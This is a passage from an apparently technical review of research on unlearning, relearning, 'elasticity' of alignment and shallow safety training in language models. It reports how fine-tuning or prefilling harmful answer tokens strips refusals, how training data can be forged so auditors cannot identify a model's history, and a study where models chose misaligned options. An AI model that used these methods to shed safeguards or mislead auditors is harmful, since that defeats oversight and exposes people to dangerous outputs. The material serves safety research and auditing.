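In both versions, the KL divergence between the oracle and each of its students tended to zero. The comparison covered the full probabilities for every token, including those in the Korean text and the multiplication problems.

Lee and colleagues then trained the oracle and both students on the missing material for 500 steps. The student that had once learned Korean relearned it quickly. The oracle and the fresh student learned much more slowly, at nearly equal speeds. The same pattern appeared in the arithmetic models and held at every learning rate tested.

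The fresh student, the control, had the same teacher, data and loss as the formerly bilingual student, so learning to copy the oracle cannot explain the fast relearning. The difference must come from the students' starting weights. Because the match was close but not exact, the experiment does not show whether those weights acted through different gradients or through small leftover differences in probability.

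Kaleem's results suggest that leftover probabilities are not the whole explanation. His suppressed models started with the correct answer at a far lower probability than the never-taught copy. If only the starting logit mattered, as in the two-option example, a start at −70 would take nearly six times as many imitation steps as a start at −11.4. But the suppressed models recovered faster when Kaleem retrained each model on half of the forgotten people and tested it on the other half. Because he assigned the cities at random, the models could not work out the missing answers from the ones they saw, much as in Hinton and Plaut's experiment with random pairs.

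Lee and colleagues also tested whether a model with fresh weights acquires suppressed abilities when it is trained to copy a suppressed model's outputs. They suppressed multiplication and division with a method that pushes the model toward uniform guesses on those problems. Accuracy on them fell from 87% to about 1%, while accuracy on addition and subtraction fell from 87.5% to 79.5%. The suppressed model relearned the missing operations quickly, but a randomly initialised student trained to copy it learned them much more slowly. The same happened with two other unlearning methods and in the language experiment, and in some cases the student was almost as slow as the oracle. Copying helped least with an arithmetic teacher that still solved 6.8% of the multiplication and division problems, presumably because the student could learn some of its ability at these operations from its outputs.

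A further experiment varied how much of the old weights remained. The team mixed the weights of a suppressed model with random noise *N*:

$$\theta_{\text{new}}=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{suppressed}}+\alpha\beta N$$

They then trained the damaged model to copy the suppressed one, usually until it had recovered at least 95% of the suppressed model's performance on the material they wanted to keep. Setting α to 0 keeps the old weights, while setting both α and β to 1 replaces them with a fresh random start. Relearning was slower at larger values of α, and in the language experiment the relationship was roughly linear. This is good evidence that the trace is in the weights, because relearning slowed as less of the original model remained, even though the team restored similar outputs each time.

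The evidence from a larger model is weaker. Lee and colleagues applied the noise method to Gemma-2-2B, a two-billion-parameter model, and repaired it with only 0.015% as much text as its pretraining had used. They tested it on WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions used as a proxy for dangerous knowledge in biology and cybersecurity. Relearning slowed, but average scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, were 4.88% lower, so some of the slowdown could reflect general damage.

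In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) made a similar comparison with much larger models, pretraining 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. They trained one on unfiltered text. For others, they removed documents that might teach knowledge related to biological threats, which made up 8% to 9% of all documents in the strictest version. They also applied circuit breaking, a method that disrupts a model's internal processing of a chosen topic, to the unfiltered model.

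Before any retraining, filtering and circuit breaking looked about equally effective. Circuit breaking did slightly better on multiple-choice questions about the removed topic, filtering did slightly better when the model had to judge each answer separately, and both had only minor effects on general ability. But the filtered models still resisted relearning the topic after 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of text about it, more than ten times as much training as the circuit-broken models withstood.

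The models also responded differently to untargeted training. When O'Brien and colleagues trained them on ordinary Wikipedia text, the effect of circuit breaking quickly wore off, while the filtered models' scores on the removed topic did not change. This is close to what a provenance test needs, which is a clear difference in how two models with roughly similar scores respond to the same unrelated data. However, the models were much less closely matched than those in Lee and colleagues' experiment. Circuit breaking also trained only small LoRA additions in six layers at the end, whereas filtering shaped every weight from the start, so the result could partly reflect how easily a small late addition loses its effect.

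Filtering removed knowledge but not the ability to use it. When O'Brien and colleagues put a passage containing the answer in the prompt, the filtered models answered well, but models with circuit breaking did not. An open-book test can therefore distinguish a missing fact from a disrupted process without any retraining, even when a closed-book test cannot. The team also added false documents about the topic to the training data, expecting this to slow relearning further, but found no convincing benefit over filtering alone.

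These experiments show that a model's history can affect how it responds to further training even when its outputs do not reveal that history. But they compare models that once learned something with models that never did, and none compares imitation with reward. In Lee and colleagues' main experiment, every model learned by predicting text or by copying another model's probabilities. Two models that learned to refuse, one from written examples and the other from scores, have usually also been through the same pretraining, so they probably differ less than a model that learned Korean differs from one that never saw it. Lee and colleagues' use of a fresh student would still be useful for comparing those two models, since a tester could train a separate model to copy the reward-trained model's outputs.

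### How long the trace lasts

Slow relearning does not prove that a model never learned something, because long enough training can erase the traces of earlier learning. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, measured how long this takes. They pretrained small transformers on strings from an artificial grammar, then fine-tuned them on strings that used only some of its rules (half of them in the main experiment).

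The models soon stopped using the deleted rules when they generated text. Internally, they still treated a deleted rule and its surviving alternatives as equivalent, and when a deleted rule appeared in a prompt, they could still use it to predict what came next. Both effects took orders of magnitude more training steps to fade.

Luo and colleagues attribute the two speeds to different parts of each update. The average gradient pushes steadily against the deleted rules. If every step moves a weight by about η, the learning rate, in the same direction, the weight travels about η*t* in *t* steps, so changing the behaviour takes a number of steps proportional to 1/η. Random variation between batches pushes the weight back and forth, so it drifts only about η√*t*, and drifting a given distance takes a number of steps proportional to 1/η². Experiments at three learning rates fitted both predictions.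 Halving the learning rate should therefore double the time needed to suppress a behaviour and quadruple the time needed to erase the internal traces.

A similar pattern appeared in a model pretrained on English and French and then fine-tuned on English alone. It stopped producing French well before 100 steps, but its internal handling of French deteriorated only after about 100. The model recovered French immediately if French data returned before that point, and relearned it much more slowly if the data returned later. In the artificial grammar, two changes to training affected how long the traces lasted without affecting how fast the behaviour disappeared. A penalty for moving away from the pretrained weights preserved the traces, while strong weight decay, which shrinks all weights toward zero, erased them sooner.

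Fast relearning is better evidence about a model's past training than slow relearning. If a model learns an ability much faster than a suitable comparison model that was never taught it, it probably learned the ability before. If it learns slowly, it may never have had the ability, or its developer may have trained it for long enough, or with enough weight decay, to erase the traces. Luo and colleagues studied only supervised fine-tuning, so it is not known whether traces fade at the same rate under reinforcement learning.

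### Why the weights cannot identify a history exactly

A retraining test can detect only what is in the weights, and different histories can produce the same weights. A gradient update usually depends on the average gradient over a batch of examples. If two examples have gradients of 1 and 3 for some weight, and two others both have gradients of 2, either pair gives that weight the same update. A developer could get the same model from two different datasets by choosing examples so that the average gradients match at every step.

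Researchers who study unlearning call this forging. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021) proves that forging is possible in some cases when a model is trained in small batches, under realistic assumptions about how developers collect their data. In those cases, no one can tell from the weights whether the developer used a particular set of examples. *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (2025), a survey, describes a simple version in which a developer replaces each example with the most similar one from the remaining data. An imperfect match can still fool an auditor who compares weights or training logs.

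*The Measure of Deception* (2025) cites earlier work that found exact forging unrealistic on actual computers, because small rounding errors grow during training. Two developers are also unlikely to arrive at the same weights by accident. The possibility of forging still rules out a guarantee of identification, but it leaves room for evidence that works for most models.

The same problem applies to imitation and reward, because Jiang and colleagues showed that SFT is a special case of the policy gradient. In the two-option model, a developer who uses policy gradient with a reward of 1/*p* for the desired answer gets an expected step of η(1 − *p*), the same as under imitation. If the developer keeps adjusting the reward as *p* changes, the two runs follow the same path in expectation, and no later test can distinguish their end points. Ordinary rewards are not adjusted this way, so real imitation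 and reward runs may well leave different weights, but any difference would come from the particular rewards and data rather than from which of the two methods was used.

Some models with different weights still respond to training in the same way. *Exploring the Complexity of Deep Neural Networks through Functional Equivalence* (2023) points out that reordering the neurons in a hidden layer, together with their connections, leaves a network's function unchanged. Reordering does not change how the network learns either, because each neuron receives the same updates in its new position. In the two-weight model, (1, 4) and (4, 1) produce identical retraining curves, but (2, 2) produces a different one.

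Training might also push models with different histories toward similar internal solutions. *Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2026) shows that two linear networks can compute the same function with different internal representations, but that the range of possible representations narrows when a network has to withstand random noise in its weights. If ordinary training favours such robust solutions, some traces of a model's history could disappear before anyone tests for them.

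The remaining evidence is statistical. Suppose a tester builds reference models with known histories and finds that 80% of those with suppressed knowledge relearn it within 50 steps, compared with 10% of those that never had it. Relearning that quickly is then eight times as likely in a model that once had the knowledge. If an unknown model does so, the probability that it once had the knowledge rises to 89% if the tester initially put it at 50%, but only to 47% if the tester initially put it at 10%. These numbers are invented, and the calculation is valid only if the reference models resemble the unknown one in size, architecture and training.

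In some of his models, Kaleem froze the lower layers during unlearning, so the facts certainly remained there. He compared the relearning gains for the 48 forgotten people in one of these models with the gains in a copy that was never taught the facts. A randomly chosen person from the suppressed model had a higher gain than a randomly chosen person from the never-taught copy 65% to 80% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The same comparison using behaviour before retraining gave 51% to 58%. Relearning was therefore informative but far from decisive for any single fact, although a tester can combine many facts.

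Relearning also revealed traces that another internal test missed. Kaleem trained simple classifiers to identify the forgotten cities from the models' internal activations. On Qwen3 models in which unlearning had also changed the lower layers, the classifiers did about as badly as on the never-taught copy, yet these models still relearned the facts faster than that copy did. He measured relearning against only one never-taught copy per model, so it is unclear how much these figures would vary with a different random seed.

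## Elasticity: do models drift back toward pretraining behaviour?

In O'Brien and colleagues' experiments, training on unrelated Wikipedia text undid circuit breaking. One proposed explanation is that fine-tuned models generally tend to return to what they learned in pretraining. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) call this tendency elasticity in *Language Models Resist Alignment*. They use "alignment" to mean the later training that makes a model behave as people intend, such as fine-tuning on safe answers. If they are right, further training should move any aligned model in a predictable direction, at a speed that depends on how much data was used in each stage.

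### Training as compression

The argument starts from a known link between prediction and compression. If a model assigns probability *p* to the next token, a compressor can use the model to store that token in about −log₂ *p* bits. A token with probability 1/2 takes one bit, and a token with probability 1/8 takes three. Pretraining and SFT both minimise the average number of bits per token, so one can treat training as a search for the shortest code for the training data.

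Ji and colleagues simplify text to strings of 0s and 1s and arrange all the responses in a dataset as a branching tree, in which each branch carries a probability. They assume that a model learns the top *d* levels of the tree perfectly and nothing below them, and that larger models reach deeper levels. A model that learns from several datasets learns one combined tree, in which the probability of a response is an average weighted by the size of each dataset:

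$$p^{D}=\frac{\sum_i |D_i|\,p^{D_i}}{\sum_i |D_i|}$$

Their formal definition of elasticity starts with a model *p*₀ that becomes *p*₁ after training on an alignment dataset *D*ₐ. Elasticity exists if some simple operation with a much smaller dataset *D*_b turns *p*₁ into a model within a fixed distance of *p*₀. In the compression setting, the distance depends on how well each model compresses the data.

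This definition requires only that a smaller dataset can undo the alignment, and that dataset may consist entirely of unsafe answers chosen for the purpose. The informal claim that models tend to revert under further fine-tuning is stronger, because it applies even when nobody is trying to reverse the alignment. A model could meet the definition without having that tendency.

### The theorem and the spring

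The main theorem concerns three datasets: a large one *D*₁ for pretraining, a small one *D*₂ for alignment, and a still smaller one *D*₃ that disturbs the model. Let *k* = |*D*₁|/|*D*₂| and *l* = |*D*₃|/|*D*₂|, and let γ₁ and γ₂ be normalised measures of how well the model compresses the first two datasets. The theorem is

$$\frac{d\gamma_2}{dl}=\Theta\!\left(k\,\frac{d\gamma_1}{dl}\right)$$

where Θ means "equal up to a constant factor". As the disturbance grows, performance on the alignment data changes about *k* times as fast as performance on the pretraining data. For a model with 3 trillion tokens of pretraining and 3 million tokens of alignment data, *k* is a million. Ji and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning damages alignment far more than it damages pretraining, and that the model therefore ends up closer to its pretraining behaviour.

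They compare this to two springs joined end to end. The same force stretches both, but the stiffer spring stretches less, so stiffness times stretch is equal for the two. In the model, dataset size takes the place of stiffness and a change in KL divergence takes the place of stretch:

$$F\propto |D_i|\cdot \Delta D_{\mathrm{KL}}\!\left(P_{\theta}\,\|\,P_{D_i}\right)$$

Comparing a model to a spring can mislead, because a stretched spring pulls back by itself but a model changes only when someone trains it. The fine-tuning loss normally includes no pretraining data, so pretraining can influence the result only through the weights it produced.

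The theorem, in contrast, treats all three datasets as compressed together. Suppose the pretraining data contain 1,000 responses to dangerous requests, of which 10% are refusals, and the alignment data contain 10 responses, of which 90% are refusals. The combined model refuses (100 + 9)/1,010, or 10.8%, of dangerous requests, so it is hardly aligned. In practice, a small amount of alignment data can make a model refuse nearly every dangerous request because alignment training comes last. If the two datasets hardly compete over chat prompts because pretraining text rarely looks like a chat, then the ratio of their sizes should not matter much for those prompts either.

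In the same example, one dataset becomes harder to compress and the other easier, whereas under the theorem both should become harder. Adding one compliant response slightly lowers the refusal probability, so the average alignment example takes about 0.0013 more bits to store and the average pretraining example about 0.000013 fewer. Adding one refusal has the reverse effect. The two changes do differ in size by a factor of 100, as the theorem requires.

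This holds beyond the example. Before the disturbance, the combined model is the best code for the combined data, so a very small change leaves the total compressed size the same to first order, and any increase for one dataset is offset by a decrease for the other. The published proof does not reach this result because it replaces *kx*₁ + *x*₂ with *kx*₁ at a step where the dropped term is as large as the answer. Without that approximation, a disturbance from data unrelated to either dataset makes the alignment data slightly easier to compress, because it spreads some probability onto responses that are rare in pretraining.

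The theorem still supports a claim about sensitivity. Further fine-tuning shifts behaviour learned from a small share of the data more easily than behaviour learned from the rest, by a factor close to the ratio of dataset sizes, but the direction of the shift depends on the new data. This is weaker than a general pull toward pretraining behaviour, so evidence for such a pull has to come from experiments.

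### Resistance

Ji and colleagues divide elasticity into resistance, in which a pretrained model keeps its original behaviour, and rebound, in which an aligned model returns to that behaviour quickly. To test for resistance, they fine-tuned a pretrained model on a dataset in three equal parts and saved a checkpoint after each. They collected each checkpoint's answers to held-out prompts, then trained later checkpoints on earlier checkpoints' answers and earlier checkpoints on later ones' answers. If models resist alignment, training a later checkpoint on an earlier one's answers should be easier, with a lower training loss.

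The loss was lower when a later checkpoint was trained on an earlier one's answers than in the reverse direction in all 27 comparisons, across three Llama models from Meta and three datasets. For Llama2-7B on Alpaca, a set of general instructions and answers, training the second checkpoint on the first one's answers gave a loss of 0.1589, against 0.2018 for the reverse. The widest gap was 0.2268 against 0.3229, for Llama3-8B. Other gaps were tiny, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721 for Llama2-7B on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions.

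The consistency could have a cause other than resistance, because the loss on a set of answers depends partly on how predictable the answers are. Suppose an earlier checkpoint gives one of two answers 90% of the time and a later one gives the same answer 70% of the time. The later checkpoint's loss on the earlier one's answers is 0.44, while the reverse is 0.76. Most of that gap arises because the earlier checkpoint's answers vary less. Subtracting each checkpoint's loss on its own answers from the other checkpoint's loss on them would remove this effect.

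Going backward may also be easier because the later checkpoint has already been trained on all the data behind the earlier one, while the earlier checkpoint has not been trained on the later data. The experiment does not directly test for a pull toward pretraining, since every set of answers came from a fine-tuned checkpoint rather than the pretrained model.

### Rebound

To test for rebound, Ji and colleagues fine-tuned Llama2-7B and Gemma-2B on 1,000, 2,000, 5,000 or 10,000 "positive" examples, then on 100 to 2,000 "negative" ones. In one task, these were favourable and unfavourable film reviews from IMDb. In the other, they were safe and unsafe answers from BeaverTails, a dataset about harmful requests. Separate models scored the sentiment or safety of the outputs.

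Models with more positive training started with better scores than models with less, but their scores fell faster and ended up worse. In every case, scores fell steeply at first and then levelled off. The team attributes the steep fall to rebound and the levelling off to resistance as the model nears its pretraining behaviour.

The fall was not spontaneous, because the negative data trained the model directly against the earlier behaviour. Any learner trained on unfavourable reviews should start writing them, and most learning curves are steep at first and flatter later. It is more interesting that the curves crossed. If each step depended only on a model's current score, a model that started higher could fall to the same level as the others but never below it. Something about the longer positive training, other than the score it produced, must have made the behaviour easier to reverse. Provenance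 tests are meant to detect hidden effects of this kind, although here the hidden difference was the amount of imitation training.

The same pattern appeared when the researchers reversed the order, training on negative examples first, and when they used DPO instead of SFT for the second stage. Among Alibaba's Qwen models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters, the initial fall was steeper for larger models, and a 72-billion-parameter model also showed the pattern. The fall was also steeper for later pretraining checkpoints of TinyLlama, a small open model, both between 0.1 and 1 trillion tokens and between 2 and 3 trillion.

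These trends fit the theory, but larger and better-trained models also tend to learn more from each example, including negative ones. A control task unrelated to sentiment or safety would show how much of the steeper fall is due to faster learning alone. The experiments also do not test the theory's numerical prediction that tripling the pretraining data should roughly triple the relative sensitivity of the alignment data.

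Ji and colleagues list as a limitation their assumption that probabilities in the tree follow a Pareto distribution, in which a few responses are far more common than the rest. They also say that cost kept them from testing elasticity systematically throughout pretraining and alignment, and leave open how much training data a model needs before elasticity appears.

### A replication with a different explanation

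Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, repeated the rebound experiment on the newer models Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B and, for some tasks, Qwen3-8B. They again found a rapid return to the starting level after safety training. The return was rapid regardless of how long the first stage had lasted, whereas Ji and colleagues had found a faster fall after more positive training.

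The effect also worked in the other direction. The team trained models on harmful advice, which made them misbehave broadly, and then removed most of the misbehaviour with a few steps of training on good advice. Further training can therefore quickly remove behaviours that didn't come from safety training, as well as those that did.

Huang and colleagues explain rebound without using the amount of pretraining data. SFT lowers the probability of what the model currently says and raises the probability of what the data contain. They call the first part the rebound force and the second the driving force. In the simplest version, where training on one answer does not affect any other directly, the rebound force on the probability of an aligned answer is proportional to

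$$-\pi^{+}\sum_i (q_i^{+})^2+\pi^{-}\sum_j (q_j^{-})^2$$

Here π⁺ and π⁻ are the probabilities of an aligned and a non-aligned answer, and *q*⁺ and *q*⁻ describe how the model splits each among particular answers. Suppose a model refuses 90% of the time, always with the same sentence, and spreads its compliant answers evenly over 100 versions. The rebound term is −0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.01, or about −0.90. If the model instead uses ten refusal sentences equally often, the first sum falls from 1 to 0.1 and the term becomes about −0.09. A narrow behaviour should therefore be easier to reverse than a varied one.

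If the new data exactly match the model's current outputs, the driving force cancels the rebound force and the model does not change on average. So the rebound force is part of the ordinary SFT update and does not pull the model toward any particular earlier state.

To test the prediction about narrowness, Huang and colleagues trained models on four sets of safe responses to the same harmful prompts. The narrowest set used one fixed refusal, the next used ten template sentences, the third used refusals written by another model, and the most varied used those same refusals rewritten in ten styles. They then trained each model on either unsafe answers or a cleaned version of Alpaca. In both cases, models with narrower safety training lost safety faster when compared at the same safety level.

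The Alpaca runs provide the untargeted test that the original rebound experiment lacked. But Poppi and Lukas (2026) note in *A Gravitational Interpretation of Safety Reversion Under Fine-Tuning* that Huang and colleagues had also used Alpaca to teach the base models to follow instructions before the safety training. The models may have been returning to that earlier fine-tuned state rather than to pretraining. The spring formula also accounts for variety only insofar as variety changes distance, so it does not explain why one set of refusals is easier to remove than another.

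A further experiment tested whether models that had lost the behaviour had fully returned to their original state. The team stopped the reverse training when a model's safety rate was within half a percentage point of the original, then measured how much probability the model gave to the safe answers from the first stage. For Gemma-2-2B, the average log-probability per token was −1.38 in the starting model. It was −1.15 in reversed models that had received 128 steps of first-stage training and −1.04 in those that had received 1,024. After 1,024 steps and reversal, a typical token of those answers was therefore still about 40% more likely than before any safety training. Models with a longer first stage also relearned the behaviour faster.

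The behaviour had therefore returned to its starting level, but the underlying distribution had not. Part of the rise could come from the reverse training, which used the same prompts and a similar format. Testing a model given only the reverse training would measure that part. Reverse training less easily explains why the rise increased steadily with the length of the first stage, a pattern that appeared in all three repeats on the safety and sentiment tasks. However, longer first stages may also have needed longer reversals.

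### Untargeted training and the distance to the pretrained model

A more direct test is to train an aligned model on harmless data and measure how far it ends up from the pretrained model and from the original aligned model. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues did this with Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026). They chose 3,000 examples from Dolly, a set of 15,000 ordinary instructions and answers, in one of three ways: those with the largest gradients, a random sample, or those with gradients closest to the median. The table gives the KL divergence to each reference model after training, and the share of harmful requests that succeeded.

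| Model and training examples | KL to pretrained model | KL to aligned model | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, largest gradients | 0.14 | 0.25 | 18.4% |
| Qwen, random | 0.15 | 0.23 | 12.7% |
| Qwen, median gradients | 0.18 | 0.17 | 5.8% |
| Llama, largest gradients | 0.51 | 0.14 | 15.1% |
| Llama, random | 0.55 | 0.11 | 9.8% |
| Llama, median gradients | 0.68 | 0.06 | 4.9% |

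Before this training, the success rates were 2.1% for Qwen and 3.2% for Llama. The examples that damaged safety most also left the models closest to their pretrained versions. This is better evidence for elasticity than the rebound experiments, because no one chose the data to oppose safe behaviour. But even with the largest gradients, Llama remained much closer to the aligned model than to the pretrained one.

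Large gradients produce large weight changes, so these models might have moved further from their starting weights. Bach and colleagues report that clipping, which caps the size of each update, did not solve the problem, so the content of the examples seems to matter too. The large-gradient examples were mostly tasks with very short answers, such as classification, while the aligned models usually wrote at length. A model that learns to give short answers may become more like its pretrained version in style, and lose refusals as a side effect, without having any special tendency to return to pretraining behaviour.

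Bach and colleagues also checked whether the gradients pointed from the aligned weights toward the pretrained ones. Over the 1,000 weights that alignment had changed most in one part of Qwen's last layer, the average cosine similarity with that direction was 0.119 for examples with large gradients and 0.104 for those with mid-sized gradients. (A cosine of 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions.) In one part of Llama's last layer, the figures were 0.104 and 0.102. The two groups of examples did not differ in the middle layers of either model. They call this support preliminary.

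The proposed method leaves out the harmful examples. In each batch, it discards examples with unusually high or low loss, computes the gradients of the rest, and trains on the fifth of the batch whose gradients are closest to the median. After four tasks in sequence, harmful requests succeeded 6.0% of the time on Qwen3-4B, compared with 16.6% after ordinary fine-tuning. Choosing the examples with the smallest gradients instead lowered the rate to 3.0%, but average task performance fell from 58.1% to 56.3%.

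Retraining on the same dataset can therefore be a different test for each model. Two models may refuse in the same way but give ordinary answers of different lengths. Training on short answers would then produce larger gradients in the wordier model, which might lose its refusals sooner for that reason alone.

Pretraining can also affect an aligned model without any drift during later training. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter models with different amounts of text about AI systems, then tested them on scenarios with one aligned and one misaligned option. A model with ordinary pretraining data chose the misaligned option 45% of the time, and one with about 1% extra text on well-behaved AI systems chose it 9% of the time. After identical SFT and DPO, and with a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the figures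 were 34% and 9%.

Tice and colleagues cite elasticity as a reason why tendencies from pretraining may be hard to overwrite. Their result fits what Ji and colleagues call resistance, but it is not evidence of rebound, a return toward pretraining behaviour after post-training has changed it. Post-training also sometimes changed how the models ranked. A model pretrained with extra text about misaligned AI systems had the highest rate before post-training, 51%, but afterwards its rate was lower than that of the model pretrained on ordinary data.

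### Which earlier state do models return to?

A model that loses its refusals might be moving toward its pretrained version or toward some other state in which it also refuses less. Poppi and Lukas propose one such state, that of a chat assistant that follows instructions but has had no safety training. Developers rarely release such a model, so they built substitutes, which they call "helpful-only" models, by briefly fine-tuning base models on conversations from which they had removed refusals.

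They compared models by their internal activations. For a model θ, let μ_θ be the average activation in one late layer at the end of 128 harmful prompts. The reversion direction is the difference between the helpful-only model *H* and the safety-aligned model *S*:

$$v_{\mathrm{rev}}=\mu_{H}-\mu_{S}$$

Nine helpful-only versions of Llama-3.1-8B, trained on three data sources with three random seeds each, gave similar reversion directions (average cosine similarity 0.86). Poppi and Lukas then fine-tuned the aligned model on Alpaca, school maths problems or answers in a fixed data format. After four pilot runs, they fixed the test before training five more. In those five, net movement along the reversion direction made up 29.5% of the total path through activation space. Most of the movement was in other directions, but in a comparison that randomly flipped signs to remove the shared direction,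 95% of results were below 6.8%.

Harmful behaviour rose with this movement. In four runs measured at three points each, the rank correlation between alignment with the reversion direction and the rate of unsafe answers was 0.958, where 1 would mean identical rankings. However, the twelve points come from only four runs, and two quantities that both grow during training will correlate whether or not one causes the other. One run is more informative because both quantities fell between steps 20 and 100, the unsafe rate from 34.6% to 19.4% and the cosine with the reversion direction from 0.77 to 0.73.

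To test for a causal role, the researchers penalised movement along the direction during Alpaca training. After 100 steps, the unsafe rate of Llama-3.1-8B was 5.7%, compared with 24.6% after ordinary training and 2.8% before training. Rewarding movement along the direction raised the rate to 48.8%. The order was the same in all six Llama, Qwen and Gemma models they tested, with 3 to 14 billion parameters.

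But blocking a random direction often worked too. In a separate set of runs, blocking four of five random directions reduced unsafe answers, and the average reduction over all five was 9.3 percentage points, compared with 9.0 for the reversion direction. Poppi and Lukas argue that the reversion direction is still distinctive because they chose it before seeing the outcomes and ordinary training follows it, whereas no one could tell beforehand which random directions would help.

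They also trained models on their own earlier safe responses alongside the new task. This reduced movement along the direction by about 30% but cut Llama's unsafe rate from 20.7% to 0.4%. Most of the movement remained while nearly all the unsafe answers disappeared, so the direction is at best a partial measure of what makes a model unsafe.

The helpful-only state is a product of post-training, so drift toward it need not be a return to pretraining behaviour. Poppi and Lukas tested this on Llama-3.2-3B by comparing the drift from ordinary fine-tuning with the directions toward the helpful-only model and the raw base model. The drift matched the helpful-only direction better at all eight checkpoints, with cosine similarities of 0.53 to 0.78, compared with 0.35 to 0.57 for the base direction. Fine-tuning thus moved the model more in the direction of a compliant assistant than of a pure text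 predictor.

Similar training data could explain this result more simply. The helpful-only models learned from conversations without refusals, and Alpaca also consists largely of instructions that an assistant carries out. Training on similar data should move models in similar directions even if they have no tendency to revert to earlier behaviour. Poppi and Lukas acknowledge that their comparison does not rule this out, and that their helpful-only models are not ancestors of the released chat models. A stricter test would use a developer's own checkpoints from before and after safety training.

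### What elasticity implies about imitation and reward

The spring formula includes the size of each dataset and the distance between distributions, but not the kind of training signal. If two models have the same pretraining, the same amount of refusal training, and the same distance from the pretraining distribution, elasticity predicts that they will revert equally fast, even when one learned to refuse from written examples and the other from scores.

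The theory is also hard to apply to reinforcement learning, because it does not define what counts as the dataset's size. Suppose a developer trains on 1,000 prompts, samples eight answers to each, and repeats this 100 times. The dataset could be the 1,000 prompts or the 800,000 answers that the model wrote. This choice changes the behaviour's predicted stiffness under the spring formula by a factor of 800.

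The experiments do not fill this gap. Ji and colleagues conclude from their DPO runs that elasticity does not depend on the training algorithm, but they changed only the method used to reverse the behaviour, which the models had always learned through SFT. Huang and colleagues used SFT at every stage and limited their analysis of rebound to SFT. Bach and colleagues, like Poppi and Lukas, mostly started from released chat models, whose alignment may combine several methods.

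Reward could still affect the speed of reversion indirectly. Reinforcement learning may leave a model closer to its starting point than SFT does, or give it a narrower set of refusals, and either could change how fast the refusals disappear. A tester who saw only the retraining curves might wrongly attribute this effect to the kind of training signal itself. To check, the tester can measure the variety of each model's refusals and its KL divergence from the shared base model on a wide range of prompts before retraining begins. If imitation-trained and reward-trained models revert at different speeds, but do not when matched on both measures, then distance or variety accounts for the difference. An auditor could then infer the training method from the speed of reversion only if that method reliably produces a characteristic distance or range of refusals.

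## Is safety training shallow?

Models often stop refusing harmful requests after very little further training, and researchers commonly explain this by calling safety training shallow. "Shallow" can mean at least four things: that safety training changes only the first few tokens of an answer, that a small amount of new data can undo it, that it depends on a small part of the network, or that it leaves the older, compliant behaviour intact underneath. Safety training can be shallow in one sense but not another, so evidence for one does not establish the rest.

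### The first few tokens

The first meaning comes from Qi, Panda and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. They compared the base models Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B with their safety-trained chat versions. For each of 330 harmful instructions, they had a version of GPT-3.5-Turbo without working safeguards write a harmful answer. They then gave both versions of each model the instruction and the first part of the answer, and measured how far apart their predictions for the next token were:

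$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{aligned}}(\cdot\mid x,y_{<k})\,\|\,\pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot\mid x,y_{<k})\big)$$

Here *x* is the instruction and *y*₍<ₖ₎ is the part of the harmful answer before position *k*. The divergence was much larger at the first few tokens than at later ones, where the chat models predicted the harmful answer much as the base models did. Llama-2-7B-Chat produced harmful content 42.1% of the time when the researchers supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, and 57.0% when they supplied the first 40.

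Changing a few tokens can make a model look safe, because base models already tend to continue a refusal once it has started. The base Llama model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions. When Qi and colleagues started its answers with "I cannot", the rate fell to 16.4%, and with "I apologize, but I cannot" it fell to 2.1%. The chat version began its answers with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time.

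Where safety training changes a model's answer depends on the answer's format. *ShallowDefend* (2026) describes a model that writes an assessment before it states a decision. The model's aligned and unaligned versions diverged across the assessment, and the divergence peaked near the decision and then faded. Safety training may therefore act mainly where an answer becomes a refusal or a compliant response, which in an ordinary chatbot is the opening.

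### Deeper refusals and their persistence

Qi and colleagues tried two remedies. In the first, they trained Llama-2-7B-Chat to refuse even after a harmful answer had begun, using 256 harmful instructions, each paired with a harmful answer and a refusal. Half the time the refusal came straight after the instruction, and otherwise it came after the first 1 to 100 tokens of the harmful answer. The trained model diverged from the base model at later token positions too. When 40 harmful tokens were supplied as the start of its answer, it produced harmful content 4.5% of the time, down from 57.0%.

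Persistence improved much less. The refusals survived fine-tuning on harmless data slightly better, but training on harmful examples still removed them. *Any-Depth Alignment* (Zhang, Estornell and colleagues, 2025) tested a version of Gemma-2-9B with the same kind of recovery training. When the first 100 tokens of a harmful answer were supplied, the model refused to continue about 90% of the time. After 50 steps of fine-tuning on Alpaca, a dataset unrelated to safety, that fell to about 10%.

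The second remedy changes the further training instead of the model. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples, its rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 87.9% in six updates, and the gradients were largest at the first few tokens. They therefore designed a loss that multiplies the usual gradient for the token at position *t* by

$$w_t=2\,\sigma\!\left(\beta_t\left[\log \pi_{\text{aligned}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})-\log \pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\right]\right)$$

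where σ is the logistic function. The weight starts at 1 and shrinks as training makes the token more likely than it was in the aligned model. Suppose a token's probability has risen from 10% to 74%. With β = 2, the setting for the second to fifth tokens, its weight is about 0.04. With β = 0.1, the setting for every token after the fifth, it is still 0.90.

With this loss, the rate of harmful responses after training on harmful examples was 4.6%, compared with 88.9% after standard SFT. After training on dialogue summaries, it was 3.2%, compared with 23.4% after standard SFT, and the quality of the summaries was nearly the same. This is good evidence that changes to the first few tokens cause much of the loss of refusals. But the runs with each loss started from identical weights, so the same model could appear firm or fragile in a retraining test, depending on the loss the tester chose.

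### Why SFT and DPO both change early tokens

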